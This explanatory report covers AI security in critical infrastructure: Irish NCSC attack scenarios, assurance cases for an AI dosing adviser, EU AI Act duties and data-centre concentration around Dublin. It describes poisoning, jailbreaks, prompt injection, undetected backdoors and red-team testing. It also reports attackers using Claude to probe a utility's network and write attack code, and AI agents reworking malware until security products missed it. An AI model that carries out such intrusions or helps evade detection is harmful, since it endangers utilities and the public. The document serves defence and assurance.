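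Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without an organisation's approval, can cause harm even without an attacker. An engineer who pastes a plant drawing into a public chatbot, for example, has sent it outside the organisation. Shadow AI also makes attacks harder to investigate. If an unapproved assistant follows a hidden instruction in a document, the security team may have no record that the assistant read it.

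The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early. Most of the others doubted that blocking would work, because staff would switch to personal devices, where the organisation could not see what they used. They preferred to monitor use, train staff and offer an approved tool. This reduced shadow AI but did not end it, especially where the approved tool was worse than the unapproved ones.

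### Ireland's three scenarios and the 2023 attack

The NCSC's 2025 national assessment includes three hypothetical examples of how attacks on AI might harm Ireland. Each is only a sentence long.

In the transport example, poisoned data leads an AI traffic management system to make wrong decisions and create dangerous situations. The attacker would need access to the traffic records or the road sensors that supply them. The most likely results are badly timed lights, long queues and delayed ambulances. Conflicting green lights are less likely, because traffic signals normally have a separate safety device that prevents them whatever command the central system sends. An AI system that set speed limits on motorway signs would need a similar safeguard.

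The example of an attack on a water treatment plant's AI-controlled sensors closely resembles the false turbidity reading. The harm depends on whether an operator or a limit in the controller can stop a wrong calculation from controlling the pump. In 2026, NCSC Ireland described a similar attack, also hypothetical, in which spies alter a water monitoring system that a public body is about to retire. The system reports clean water while contamination goes unnoticed. The timing is plausible because staff may stop paying attention to a system they expect to switch off.

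In the public administration example, an attacker jailbreaks a government model, which means getting it to ignore its restrictions, so that it discloses sensitive information. The model can only disclose what it has access to, so a chatbot that answers from published leaflets has little to leak, while one connected to welfare files could do serious damage. The Bing Chat case shows that jailbreaking works, but that chatbot leaked its own instructions.

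The November 2023 attack that cut off water to up to 160 households in the west of Ireland involved no AI. According to the NCSC, the group behind it posed as activists and boasted about it on social media. The NCSC does not explain how the group got in. US agencies investigating attacks on the same make of controller that month thought the attackers had probably found devices connected to the internet with default passwords. The attackers did not have to poison or deceive a model, or know anything about water treatment.

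None of the documented attacks on AI systems described here is known to have caused as much physical harm as the households' two days without water. This may be partly because few plants yet let AI control anything important.

### Attackers who use AI

Even infrastructure operators that don't use AI face risks from it, because attackers use it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped with the investigation, describes the attack on the utility.

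The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a server linking the office network to the plant's control systems and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, listed likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

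Claude also wrote the main attack program, which ran to 17,000 lines and used publicly known techniques. Dragos found no new methods and no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. But with Claude, the attacker could build tools in hours that would once have taken days or weeks, and needed less expertise. Dragos concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring inside control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the case does support the point that defenders will have less time to react.

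Later warnings describe attackers targeting the controllers directly. In August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies said that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies called this "an active threat", though the activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet and relied on known flaws.

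In late November, Industrial Cyber Brief (2026), in *Swiss and Italian agencies warn of AI-driven automated attacks*, relayed warnings about AI agents without naming any victims. Three days later, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы* that Switzerland had officially acknowledged successful break-ins for the first time, none of which caused serious disruption.

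Anthropic has the most detailed view of how attackers use its own models. In most of the operations it disclosed in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they did not. In another case, criminals used one stolen developer key to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical attack looks like.

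Kate is more cautious, and told Powell that AI was making attacks faster but not much more sophisticated. Defenders quickly caught some recent attacks that were probably AI-written, because the people behind them lacked expertise. That pattern fits the Mexican case better than the Russian one, where experienced spies used AI to do their usual work with less effort. Such judgements date quickly. Dragos described an intrusion from January, and by October Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported new research that showed improvement in this area.

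### How much of the risk is new

Most incidents still have old causes. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, analysed nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* reports that about 77% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and that phishing was the main way into systems. For the EU's own institutions, CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* lists nine significant incidents and traces seven of them to software vulnerabilities. The most damaging attack on infrastructure that the NCSC describes took place in Ukraine in late 2022, when Russian military hackers used the power company's own software to trip the breakers at electricity substations and cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people.

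AI had not caused a surge in physical damage by the end of 2025. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure that year, down from 76 in 2024. The number should have risen if AI had already made plants much easier to disrupt. However, the count excludes incidents that were never made public and anything that happened in 2026.

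Counts like these can also hide what AI contributes, because they generally sort incidents by how the attacker got in. If an attacker uses a model to find an unpatched server in an hour instead of a week, the incident is still recorded as an unpatched server. Old weaknesses can therefore explain nearly every incident even while AI increases the number of attackers who find them before they are fixed. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility" that by 2027 the gap between organisations that keep up with AI and those that cannot will significantly affect how vulnerable critical systems are. A private water scheme with no security staff is likely to be among those that cannot keep up.

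AI adds some risks that better patching would not remove. Prompt injection is the clearest example, because it works even on a fully updated model. The damage it does grows with the authority people give agents. Poisoning is another, because the corrupted system contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. Both risks become more serious when many sites share a model.

For now, a small operator gains most from the simplest measures, which work whether or not the attacker has AI. The owners of the Irish scheme could have disconnected the controller from the internet. In Monterrey, Claude did not guess the single password for the login page between the attacker and the server linked to the plant's controls.

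## Testing and assuring an AI system in critical infrastructure

A waterworks that has installed defences against poisoned records and false readings still has to decide whether they are good enough. Engineers in other dangerous industries decide this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Britain began to require a version of the assurance case from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to explain in writing why its platform was safe enough, and a regulator could reject the explanation.

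Organisations tend to leave out the argument. A reader given a folder with a test report, an audit certificate and a training register has plenty of evidence, but cannot tell what would have to go wrong for the water to become unsafe, or which document is relevant to that.

### An assurance case for the dosing adviser

For the AI that advises on coagulant, the top claim might be: "As long as an operator approves every change of dose, nobody can make the works supply unsafe water by tampering with the adviser, its data or its cloud services." This includes the use, the harm and the possible targets, but it should also include the strength of attacker covered, such as an outsider or one employee acting alone. Attacks that reprogram the pump controller fall outside this claim and need a separate case.

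Four sub-claims support it. The figures are invented, like the works itself.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data: the adviser works from genuine readings and records, or staff notice that it does not | A second turbidity sensor at the intake; monthly checks of the data store against a read-only copy | Both sensors have the same flaw |
| Limited authority: the dose stays between 20 and 50 milligrams per litre whatever the adviser recommends | Tests of the controller at every setting; a record of who can change the limits | An attacker reaches the controller |
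| Attacks detected: staff notice a wrong dose before the water leaves the works, two hours after dosing | A turbidity meter after the filters; exercises with false readings that the shift does not expect | False alarms are so common that staff ignore them |
| Safe fallback: staff can dose correctly without the adviser for as long as necessary | Timed drills, including some in storms | The people who did the drills have left |

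Suppose a storm turns the river brown and an attacker falsifies the turbidity reading so that the water appears clear. The second sensor's reading should differ from the first. If it doesn't, the controller still blocks any dose below 20, but it allows a dose of 28 when the storm water needs 38. The operator sees a low turbidity reading and a low recommended dose that matches it, and approves the dose. Safety then depends on somebody noticing cloudy water after the filters and switching to manual dosing in time.

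Detection is therefore the weakest link, and it relies mostly on one meter. If that meter is the same make as the intake sensors and sits on the same network, one flaw could make them all fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they were independent, but could still miss one in ten if they shared a flaw. The assurance case is useful mainly because it shows that the works would gain more from a different make of meter on its own connection than from another month of testing the model.

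### Listing the components and the threats

The evidence starts with an inventory, which for the adviser would list the sensors, the data store, the training records and their sources, the model version, the software libraries, the cloud services and the accounts that connect them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, also requires organisations to record how the components depend on each other. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of their model files too. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a customer who computes a different one knows the file has changed.

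Some of the AI in a plant comes inside other products. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, warns that some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. It advises operators to ask suppliers for a list of software components, find out where the models run, and insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

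An inventory shows where each component came from, but a model with a fully documented origin can still give bad advice. The next step is threat modelling, in which staff work out how an attacker could reach each component and what they would gain. At the water works, staff might discover that a supplier's support account can write to the data store. They would then either remove that permission or record who accepted the risk and why.

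*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the Irish NCSC's June 2026 guidelines, includes two worked scenarios, one of which shows how a threat model can guide testing. A government department builds a chatbot for the public and a second version for its caseworkers, both drawing on the same knowledge base. From the outset, the department plans separate security zones for the two versions and limits the public one to material cleared for release. Its later threat model still includes the risk that someone could extract internal content through the public version, and testers then try to do so.

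A threat model covers only the attacks its writers thought of. Both CISA and NCSC-IE recommend checking the model against MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, to find attacks it omits.

### What tests can prove

Suppose the works replays 3,000 past situations through the adviser, and a chemist finds every recommended dose acceptable. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault could have stayed hidden by luck. If the adviser fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

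(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%. A higher failure rate would have produced no failures in 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time, so the works can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

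An adviser that passes every trial can still make many mistakes in use. If it makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, it makes about 35,000 a year, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 35 bad ones. The works would need more than 100,000 clean trials to support a claim of fewer than one bad recommendation a year.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use, and they often are not. Consecutive readings from one storm are nearly identical. If the 3,000 situations came from only 40 storms, and the adviser tends to get a whole storm right or wrong, the works effectively has 40 trials, and the bound for storms is about 7%.

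The bound from 3,000 clean trials holds for ordinary operation but not for inputs chosen by an attacker. Suppose the adviser recommends a dangerous dose for one combination of readings in a million. Random testing with 3,000 trials has a 0.3% chance of finding such a combination. An attacker with a copy of the model can search until they find one and then send it every time, so the failure rate on their inputs is 100%.

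Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that a poisoned model with a hidden backdoor may pass standard validation when the test data lack the trigger that activates it.

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, deals with this by having people act as attackers. At the water works, they would try to get an unsafe dose approved by any route in the threat model. For an assistant that reads email, they would hide instructions in messages. A successful attack proves there is a weakness, but testers who fail may have lacked the skill, time or access to find one, so their report should say how many days they spent, what access they had and what they tried. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's office assistant, got past several defences that would each have looked convincing on a list.

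Under the ETSI standard, operators must test a system before they deploy it. It recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

### Limits on authority and human approval

The best reason to put safety limits outside the AI is that they are much easier to verify than the model. The controller that limits the dose refuses any setting outside the range 20 to 50. An engineer can test every setting from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, which takes 1,001 tests, and read the few lines of code that make the comparison. The result holds for every recommendation, including one an attacker has chosen, until somebody changes the controller.

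Operators can also limit an AI system's connections. CISA recommends designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the control network. The water works could send its readings one way to the cloud and show the recommended dose on a separate screen, and the operator would then type it into the controls. Each change would take the operator a minute, but an attacker who took over the cloud service would gain no path to the pump. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can make up plausible but false answers.

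Human approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the operator can only reject a bad recommendation if something other than the adviser shows that it is bad, such as the second sensor or a jar of river water on the bench. The works can test approval by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators catch. If they catch 30 out of 30, the miss rate is below about 10%, by the same arithmetic as before. Operators who know they are in a simulator probably pay more attention than they would at four in the morning, so the real miss rate could be higher.

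NCSC-IE asks whether named, trained people have both the technical access and the authority to override the system. They need both, because a plant operator who sees that a dose is wrong cannot correct it alone if the change requires an engineer's password.

### Monitoring, updates and drills

Once the adviser is in use, the works should log the readings, the recommendation, the operator's decision and the model version, so that it can tell if the adviser starts behaving differently. CISA advises giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can tell its actions from a person's. Under the ETSI standard, operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so an operator could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs.

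CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real event happens. If a tamper detector wrongly flags 1% of 35,000 recommendations a year, it raises about 350 false alarms, roughly one a day, while a real attack might come once in several years or never. After a few months, most people would dismiss the alarm without looking. A detector that misses slightly more attacks but raises ten alarms a year could protect the works better.

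Updates need their own procedure because test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining can change every parameter, so trials the old version completed without failure don't count towards the new one. The works can replay the old test situations, but passing them is much weaker evidence if the developers have been adjusting the model until it passes. The works should add situations that the developers have not seen, and run the new version beside the old one for some weeks without letting it affect the dose. It should also keep the old version available in case it needs to go back.

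NCSC-IE asks public bodies for a documented process for retesting after any model update or change of data. ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but this too is a recommendation, not a requirement. In NCSC-IE's other scenario, a department with an office assistant for 500 staff checks every month that it is still opted out of having its data used for training, because an update could change the setting by accident.

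The last practice is to run the service without the AI. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to ordinary automation or manual control. At the water works, a manager could switch off the AI adviser without warning at the start of a shift, then record how long staff took to settle on a dose and how cloudy the filtered water became. Some drills should take place in storms, when dosing by hand is harder, with extra staff standing by.

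Twelve successful monthly drills are compatible with a failure rate of about 22%, so they are weak evidence of reliability. Drills are still worth doing because they expose specific faults, such as a missing reagent or a procedure that refers to a screen the works replaced two years ago.

### Comparing the guidance

NCSC-IE's guidelines for Irish public bodies set out seven principles, with the detail written as questions, such as whether a red-team exercise or independent verification has taken place. The guidelines are advisory, so a body can answer "no" without breaking any rule. Their two scenarios are about office software and a chatbot, so they offer a water utility little help with pumps and controllers.

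The ETSI standard has 13 principles and is the most specific about who must do what. It came from British government guidance, and standards bodies from more than 30 European countries commented on it, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). Like other European standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A companion specification for assessing conformity was still in development in January 2026, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported.

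Of these, only CISA's principles were written for operational technology, and they are the most useful for the dosing adviser. They are voluntary. CISA advises operators to check, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would do the job. It notes that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require.

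The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and has been adding security guidance to it. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that would adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including agents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays could matter most, because US federal agencies already have to apply the catalogue.

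| Guidance | Written for | Form | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC-IE | Irish public bodies | Questions to consider | The body itself, or an assessor under a wider security framework |
| ETSI | Developers, operators and data custodians | "Shall" and "should" provisions | Whoever the customer or contract names |
| CISA | Operators of industrial equipment | Recommendations | Nobody |
| NIST | Any organisation | Outcomes and controls | Nobody for the profile; US agencies' own assessors for the controls |

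NCSC-IE wants public bodies to apply its principles through CyFun, a general cyber security framework it already recommends for assessing them. This would let assessors examine AI as part of the same assessment. But the NCSC-IE resources page still lists the full mapping to CyFun and the workbook for recording evidence as "coming soon".

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this guidance into law for systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are systems intended as a "safety component" in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

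Whether an AI system in critical infrastructure is classed as high-risk usually depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* out for consultation in May 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies as a safety component under this draft if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a risk to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose.

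The dosing adviser probably qualifies as high-risk because of the harm its failure could cause, even if the utility bought it to save money on chemicals. The operator's approval does not change this. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission believes that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The supplier could argue that the controller's limits and the meter after the filters stop a bad recommendation from endangering anyone, but it is unclear how far a regulator would accept that.

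A utility's email assistant would normally fall outside the class, although the best-documented prompt injection attacks have targeted such assistants. The Act leaves their security largely to other laws and to the buyer.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security and keep it throughout their lives. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it resilient to faults, which they may do with backups or fail-safe plans. They must also protect it against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

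The article contains no numbers, so a provider cannot learn from it whether 3,000 clean trials are enough or how many days a red team should spend. Harmonised standards are meant to fill this gap. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standard on cyber security. NCSC-IE still described it as "upcoming" in June 2026, and the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, offered its own guide to conformity assessment while the harmonised standards awaited approval. ETSI has mapped its own standard to the Act and presents it as support for the cyber security provisions, but following it does not by itself create that presumption.

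The late standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that negotiators wanted the standards and other support in place before the rules applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, infrastructure AI and the other stand-alone high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

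For the dosing adviser, that means 16 more months without an Article 15 duty, and possibly longer. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that buys an adviser in November 2027 could run it for years outside the Act, and would have a reason to avoid improving it. The Act also lets providers of infrastructure AI assess their own conformity. National authorities can inspect and fine them later, but usually nobody independent has to look at the evidence before the system goes into service.

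### Assuring the whole system

Most research on AI security tests models, but Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that the model is the wrong unit to test in critical infrastructure. They screened 250 sources, kept 226 and sorted them by how AI changes risk: what new capabilities attackers gain, how they get in, how failures spread, who is really in control and how well the organisation can respond.

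Their main example is an assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, who is tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the recovery. A test of the model alone might find nothing wrong, since the model summarised the document correctly. The damage came from the document supply, the operator's workload and the links to other tools.

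The reviewers propose judging defences by five criteria: time from detection to containment, explanations that operators can use, robustness against combined attacks, control of the supply chain, and incident response. The first differs most from ordinary practice, because researchers usually report how accurate a detector is or how fast it runs.

At the water works, a detector might flag a false reading within one minute. The operator then takes 25 minutes to check it, 40 to reach the engineer who can disconnect the adviser, and 20 to switch to manual dosing, and the laboratory needs 45 to confirm that the water is clear. The full response takes 131 minutes, but the water leaves the works after 120. Giving the operator authority to disconnect the adviser would save 40 minutes, while a faster detector could save at most one.

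For risky or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the AI has narrow permissions, people approve its actions, and staff can reverse them. The dosing adviser with its fixed limits is a simple example.

The argument is convincing, but the review did not test it. It is a qualitative reading of other people's work, and nobody has shown that plants which meet the five criteria suffer fewer or milder incidents. The reviewers acknowledge that the evidence is thinnest on how failures spread between systems, with 23 sources compared with 157 on attackers' capabilities. Models also still need testing, because if the adviser misjudges floods, better incident response will only help staff at the works notice sooner.

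### Whether assurance becomes paperwork

The best-known assurance case to fail is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which its makers and the Ministry of Defence completed in 2005. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as a formality, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

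The same could easily happen to AI assurance. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that supports it. Much of the guidance lends itself to yes-or-no answers, and organisations do most of the checking themselves. Thapa and colleagues' list of weaknesses in current governance also includes "compliance-driven practices" that fail to improve security. Compliance can also keep small operators from more urgent work. NCSC-IE counts 72 actions in the ETSI standard, and a private water scheme that worked through them all might never get round to disconnecting its controller from the internet.

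Standards bodies have answered part of this criticism. ETSI (2026) accepts that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI that changes through updates and retraining, and has published a method for assessing conformity continuously and automatically. This keeps evidence up to date but does less to ensure that it is relevant. For example, software can confirm every hour that logging is on even if nobody reads the logs.

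Assurance is more reliable when it rests on tests the plant could fail, such as surprise drills and red-team exercises run by people who gain nothing from a pass. A signed statement that staff have been trained is weaker evidence because it can't reveal a failure. The operator can also assign someone outside the project to challenge the assurance argument, and keep a list of unfixed weaknesses that is public or at least available to the board. If a year of assurance work changes nothing in the plant, it has probably produced only paperwork.

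Some documents are still worth having. Ireland's health service had no written recovery plan when ransomware hit it in 2021. Staff who had written and rehearsed one would have known which systems to restore first, even though the plan would not have kept the attackers out.

The amount of documentation should depend on the system. A water scheme that supplies 160 households could fit its assurance case on one page. The page would state that nobody can reach the controller from the internet and that the pump cannot exceed a fixed dose, and it would give the date the caretaker last ran the plant by hand.

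## How data-centre capacity became concentrated, and how to measure it

Concentration risk is the added risk that arises when many services depend on the same place, owner or component. A waterworks can test its own AI adviser, but it cannot control how many other services rely on the same cloud provider or cluster of data centres.

Concentration of place means much of the capacity is in one area, where a single power cut or flood could stop it. Concentration of ownership means a few companies control most of the capacity, so one company's mistake or price rise affects customers wherever the machines are. Concentration of function means many services rely on one component, such as a login service or a security program. This can happen even when places and owners are varied. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers all over the world that belonged to many different owners.

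### Why data centres gathered around Dublin

Low taxes helped bring technology companies to Ireland. *Data Centres in Ireland*, by the Dublin policy institute IIEA, describes a 12.5% tax on trading profits, lower than in other developed countries, and generous research tax credits. The rate for large companies is now 15%. Sixteen of the world's twenty largest technology firms have European headquarters or data infrastructure in the country.

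Tax does not fully explain why data centres are built in Ireland, because a company can book its sales in Dublin and keep its servers in Finland. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a report for the Department of Enterprise, accepts that some of the computer services exported through Irish companies probably come from data centres abroad. KPMG says that subsea cables to America and Europe, access to power, and a temperate climate that makes cooling cheaper also helped attract data centres to Ireland.

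The state also helped. In 2017 IDA Ireland, the agency that seeks foreign investment, hired engineers to find suitable land for data centres. In 2018 a minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that the study was complete but too commercially sensitive to publish. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation also intended to add data centres to the planning law on strategic infrastructure.

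Once a few companies had built around Dublin, others had reasons to join them. Companies in neighbouring buildings can exchange data over a short cable instead of paying a carrier, and each newcomer attracts more suppliers and customers. A cloud provider that chooses Dublin for one building also usually puts several there, because copying every change between availability zones takes too long if the zones are far apart. Amazon, for example, keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other.

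Strain on the grid eventually halted new data-centre connections in the Dublin area for four years, according to an industry-commissioned study reported in the Irish Examiner's *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector*. The Department of Enterprise's *Government Statement on the Role of Data Centres in Ireland’s Enterprise Strategy* directed the little new capacity there was to other regions. But the existing data centres remained, and operators continued to fill the sites they had already connected.

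### Why a few companies own so much, and why services share components

Large providers have lower costs. In Ireland a hyperscale building averages 43 megawatts (MW) of capacity, compared with 4 MW for a building that rents small spaces to many tenants, so its operator can spread the cost of guards, engineers and backup equipment over far more computing. Software adds even more to this advantage, since a control plane, the software that manages a cloud service, costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. AI strengthens the advantage. *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, from the campaign group Balanced Economy Project, argues that AI favours the companies with the most money and the most established networks.

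Customers also find it hard to switch providers. If the water works had built its dosing adviser on one provider's database and AI tools, switching would mean rewriting the software, moving years of records, retraining its staff and repeating many of its safety tests. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the global cloud infrastructure market, according to the Balanced Economy Project. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, put their share in Europe at about 70% in 2025, and that of European providers at about 15%. These are shares of spending, so they do not show how many hospitals or utilities each company serves.

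Functional concentration has a simpler cause. Copying software costs almost nothing, so one good product can serve everyone, and cautious buyers prefer a product that thousands of others have already tried. These choices are sensible individually, but together they create a shared dependence that nobody planned. A utility may not know about this dependence, because two software suppliers it hires to back each other up may both check passwords through the same third company.

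### Ireland's data centres in figures

KPMG counted 72 operational data-centre buildings on 36 sites in 2025. Total capacity was 1,543 MW, up from about 100 MW in 2010. The Greater Dublin Area had 69 of the buildings and more than 99% of the capacity.

| Type of data centre | Sites | Buildings | Capacity (MW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale: very large sites that a company uses itself or rents out in bulk | 9 | 32 | 1,363 | 88% |
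| Small-scale wholesale: one or a few tenants | 3 | 7 | 84 | 5% |
| Retail colocation: many small tenants | 16 | 24 | 92 | 6% |
| Enterprise: one organisation's own systems | 8 | 9 | 5 | Under 1% |

The 88% is the share of large facilities, some of which belong to landlords, so it is not exactly the hyperscalers' share. The best available figure for ownership is older. Around 2020, fDi Intelligence reported an industry count in which Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft owned 26 of Ireland's 60 data centres and 77% of the capacity. They may have used an even larger share, since cloud companies also rent space from landlords.

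Other counts of buildings differ widely. The industry study in the Irish Examiner lists 105 facilities and 35 operators, while TASC's *Nearly 90% of Dublin’s data centres are in economically-deprived areas* (2026) gives 127, including planned sites. KPMG left out planned and publicly owned sites. A count of buildings is a poor measure of concentration because it gives a small company's server hall the same weight as a 43 MW hyperscale building.

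Electricity use is a better measure. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported in July 2026 that data centres used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity in Ireland, while homes used 28%. Data centres' share was 5% in 2015. The CSO has no separate category for data centres, so it finds them by searching for operators' names and examining very large customers. This method may miss small data centres, but that matters little because a few easily identified sites use most of the sector's electricity, as FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* points out.

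Consumption of 7,663 gigawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year averages about 875 MW, or 57% of the capacity KPMG counted. The average is lower because capacity is the most a site can support, and few sites run at their limit. This gap also explains how consumption could nearly double between 2021 and 2025 while new connections around Dublin had largely stopped.

### The claim that Ireland holds 30% of Europe's data

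The best-known figure for Ireland's importance, and the weakest, comes from the NCSC's 2019 strategy, which puts Ireland's share of all EU data at over 30% "according to some estimates". The strategy does not identify those estimates or explain whether "data" means all stored data, only the original copies, or the traffic that passes through.

The Irish Times' *Cyber attack on Irish data centres would badly hit economy, report warns* repeated the figure with the NCSC's qualification. CISO MAG's *Critical Concerns Over Cybersecurity Soar in Ireland* omitted the qualification and presented the figure as the strategy's own finding. No official count is likely to resolve the question soon. In 2022 a minister told the Oireachtas that the responsible department had "no role in monitoring or regulating data hosted in data centres in Ireland".

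Electricity use provides a rough check on the 30% figure. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that data centres in the EU used between 45 and 65 terawatt-hours in 2022. Ireland's used 5.3 terawatt-hours, or 8% to 12% of the total. This does not disprove the 30% figure, because a disk storing data uses far less power than a processor running an AI model, so Ireland could store more data than its share of electricity use suggests. But nothing published supports the figure. A safer estimate is that Ireland has about a tenth of the EU's data-centre activity, which is still a large share for a country with just over 1% of the EU's population.

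### Dublin and the other clusters

Dublin's rank among data-centre cities depends on the measure. Around 2020 its market was smaller overall than those of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris, according to fDi Intelligence, but it led Europe in attracting hyperscale sites. By 2024 Synergy ranked it third in the world for large data centres, behind Virginia and Beijing, as eNCA's *Ireland's data centres power digital age, drain the grid* reported.

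The difference comes from the history of the cities. Frankfurt, London and Amsterdam grew around banks and internet exchanges, the buildings where networks swap traffic, and many of their data centres rent space to large numbers of tenants. Paris also has a large rental market. In Dublin, a few companies own most of the capacity and use it themselves. An outage in Frankfurt might therefore affect more separate operators, while one in Dublin would have more effect on the large cloud providers and their customers.

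Northern Virginia is far larger than any of the European clusters. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centres in Virginia used about 34 terawatt-hours in 2023, a quarter of the state's electricity. Ireland's data centres used 6.3 terawatt-hours that year, or 21% of the country's electricity. The shares are similar, but Virginia belongs to a much larger grid and can draw on power from neighbouring states.

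Data centres may use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in any other country, according to FactCheckNI. KPMG objects that this partly reflects how little heavy industry Ireland has. In Germany, a steelworks adds to the national total, so Frankfurt's data centres account for a smaller share of it. This is a fair objection to the percentage as a measure, but Dublin's grid is still crowded.

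### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single owner scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 50% adds 2,500, while ten firms with 5% each add only 250 in total.

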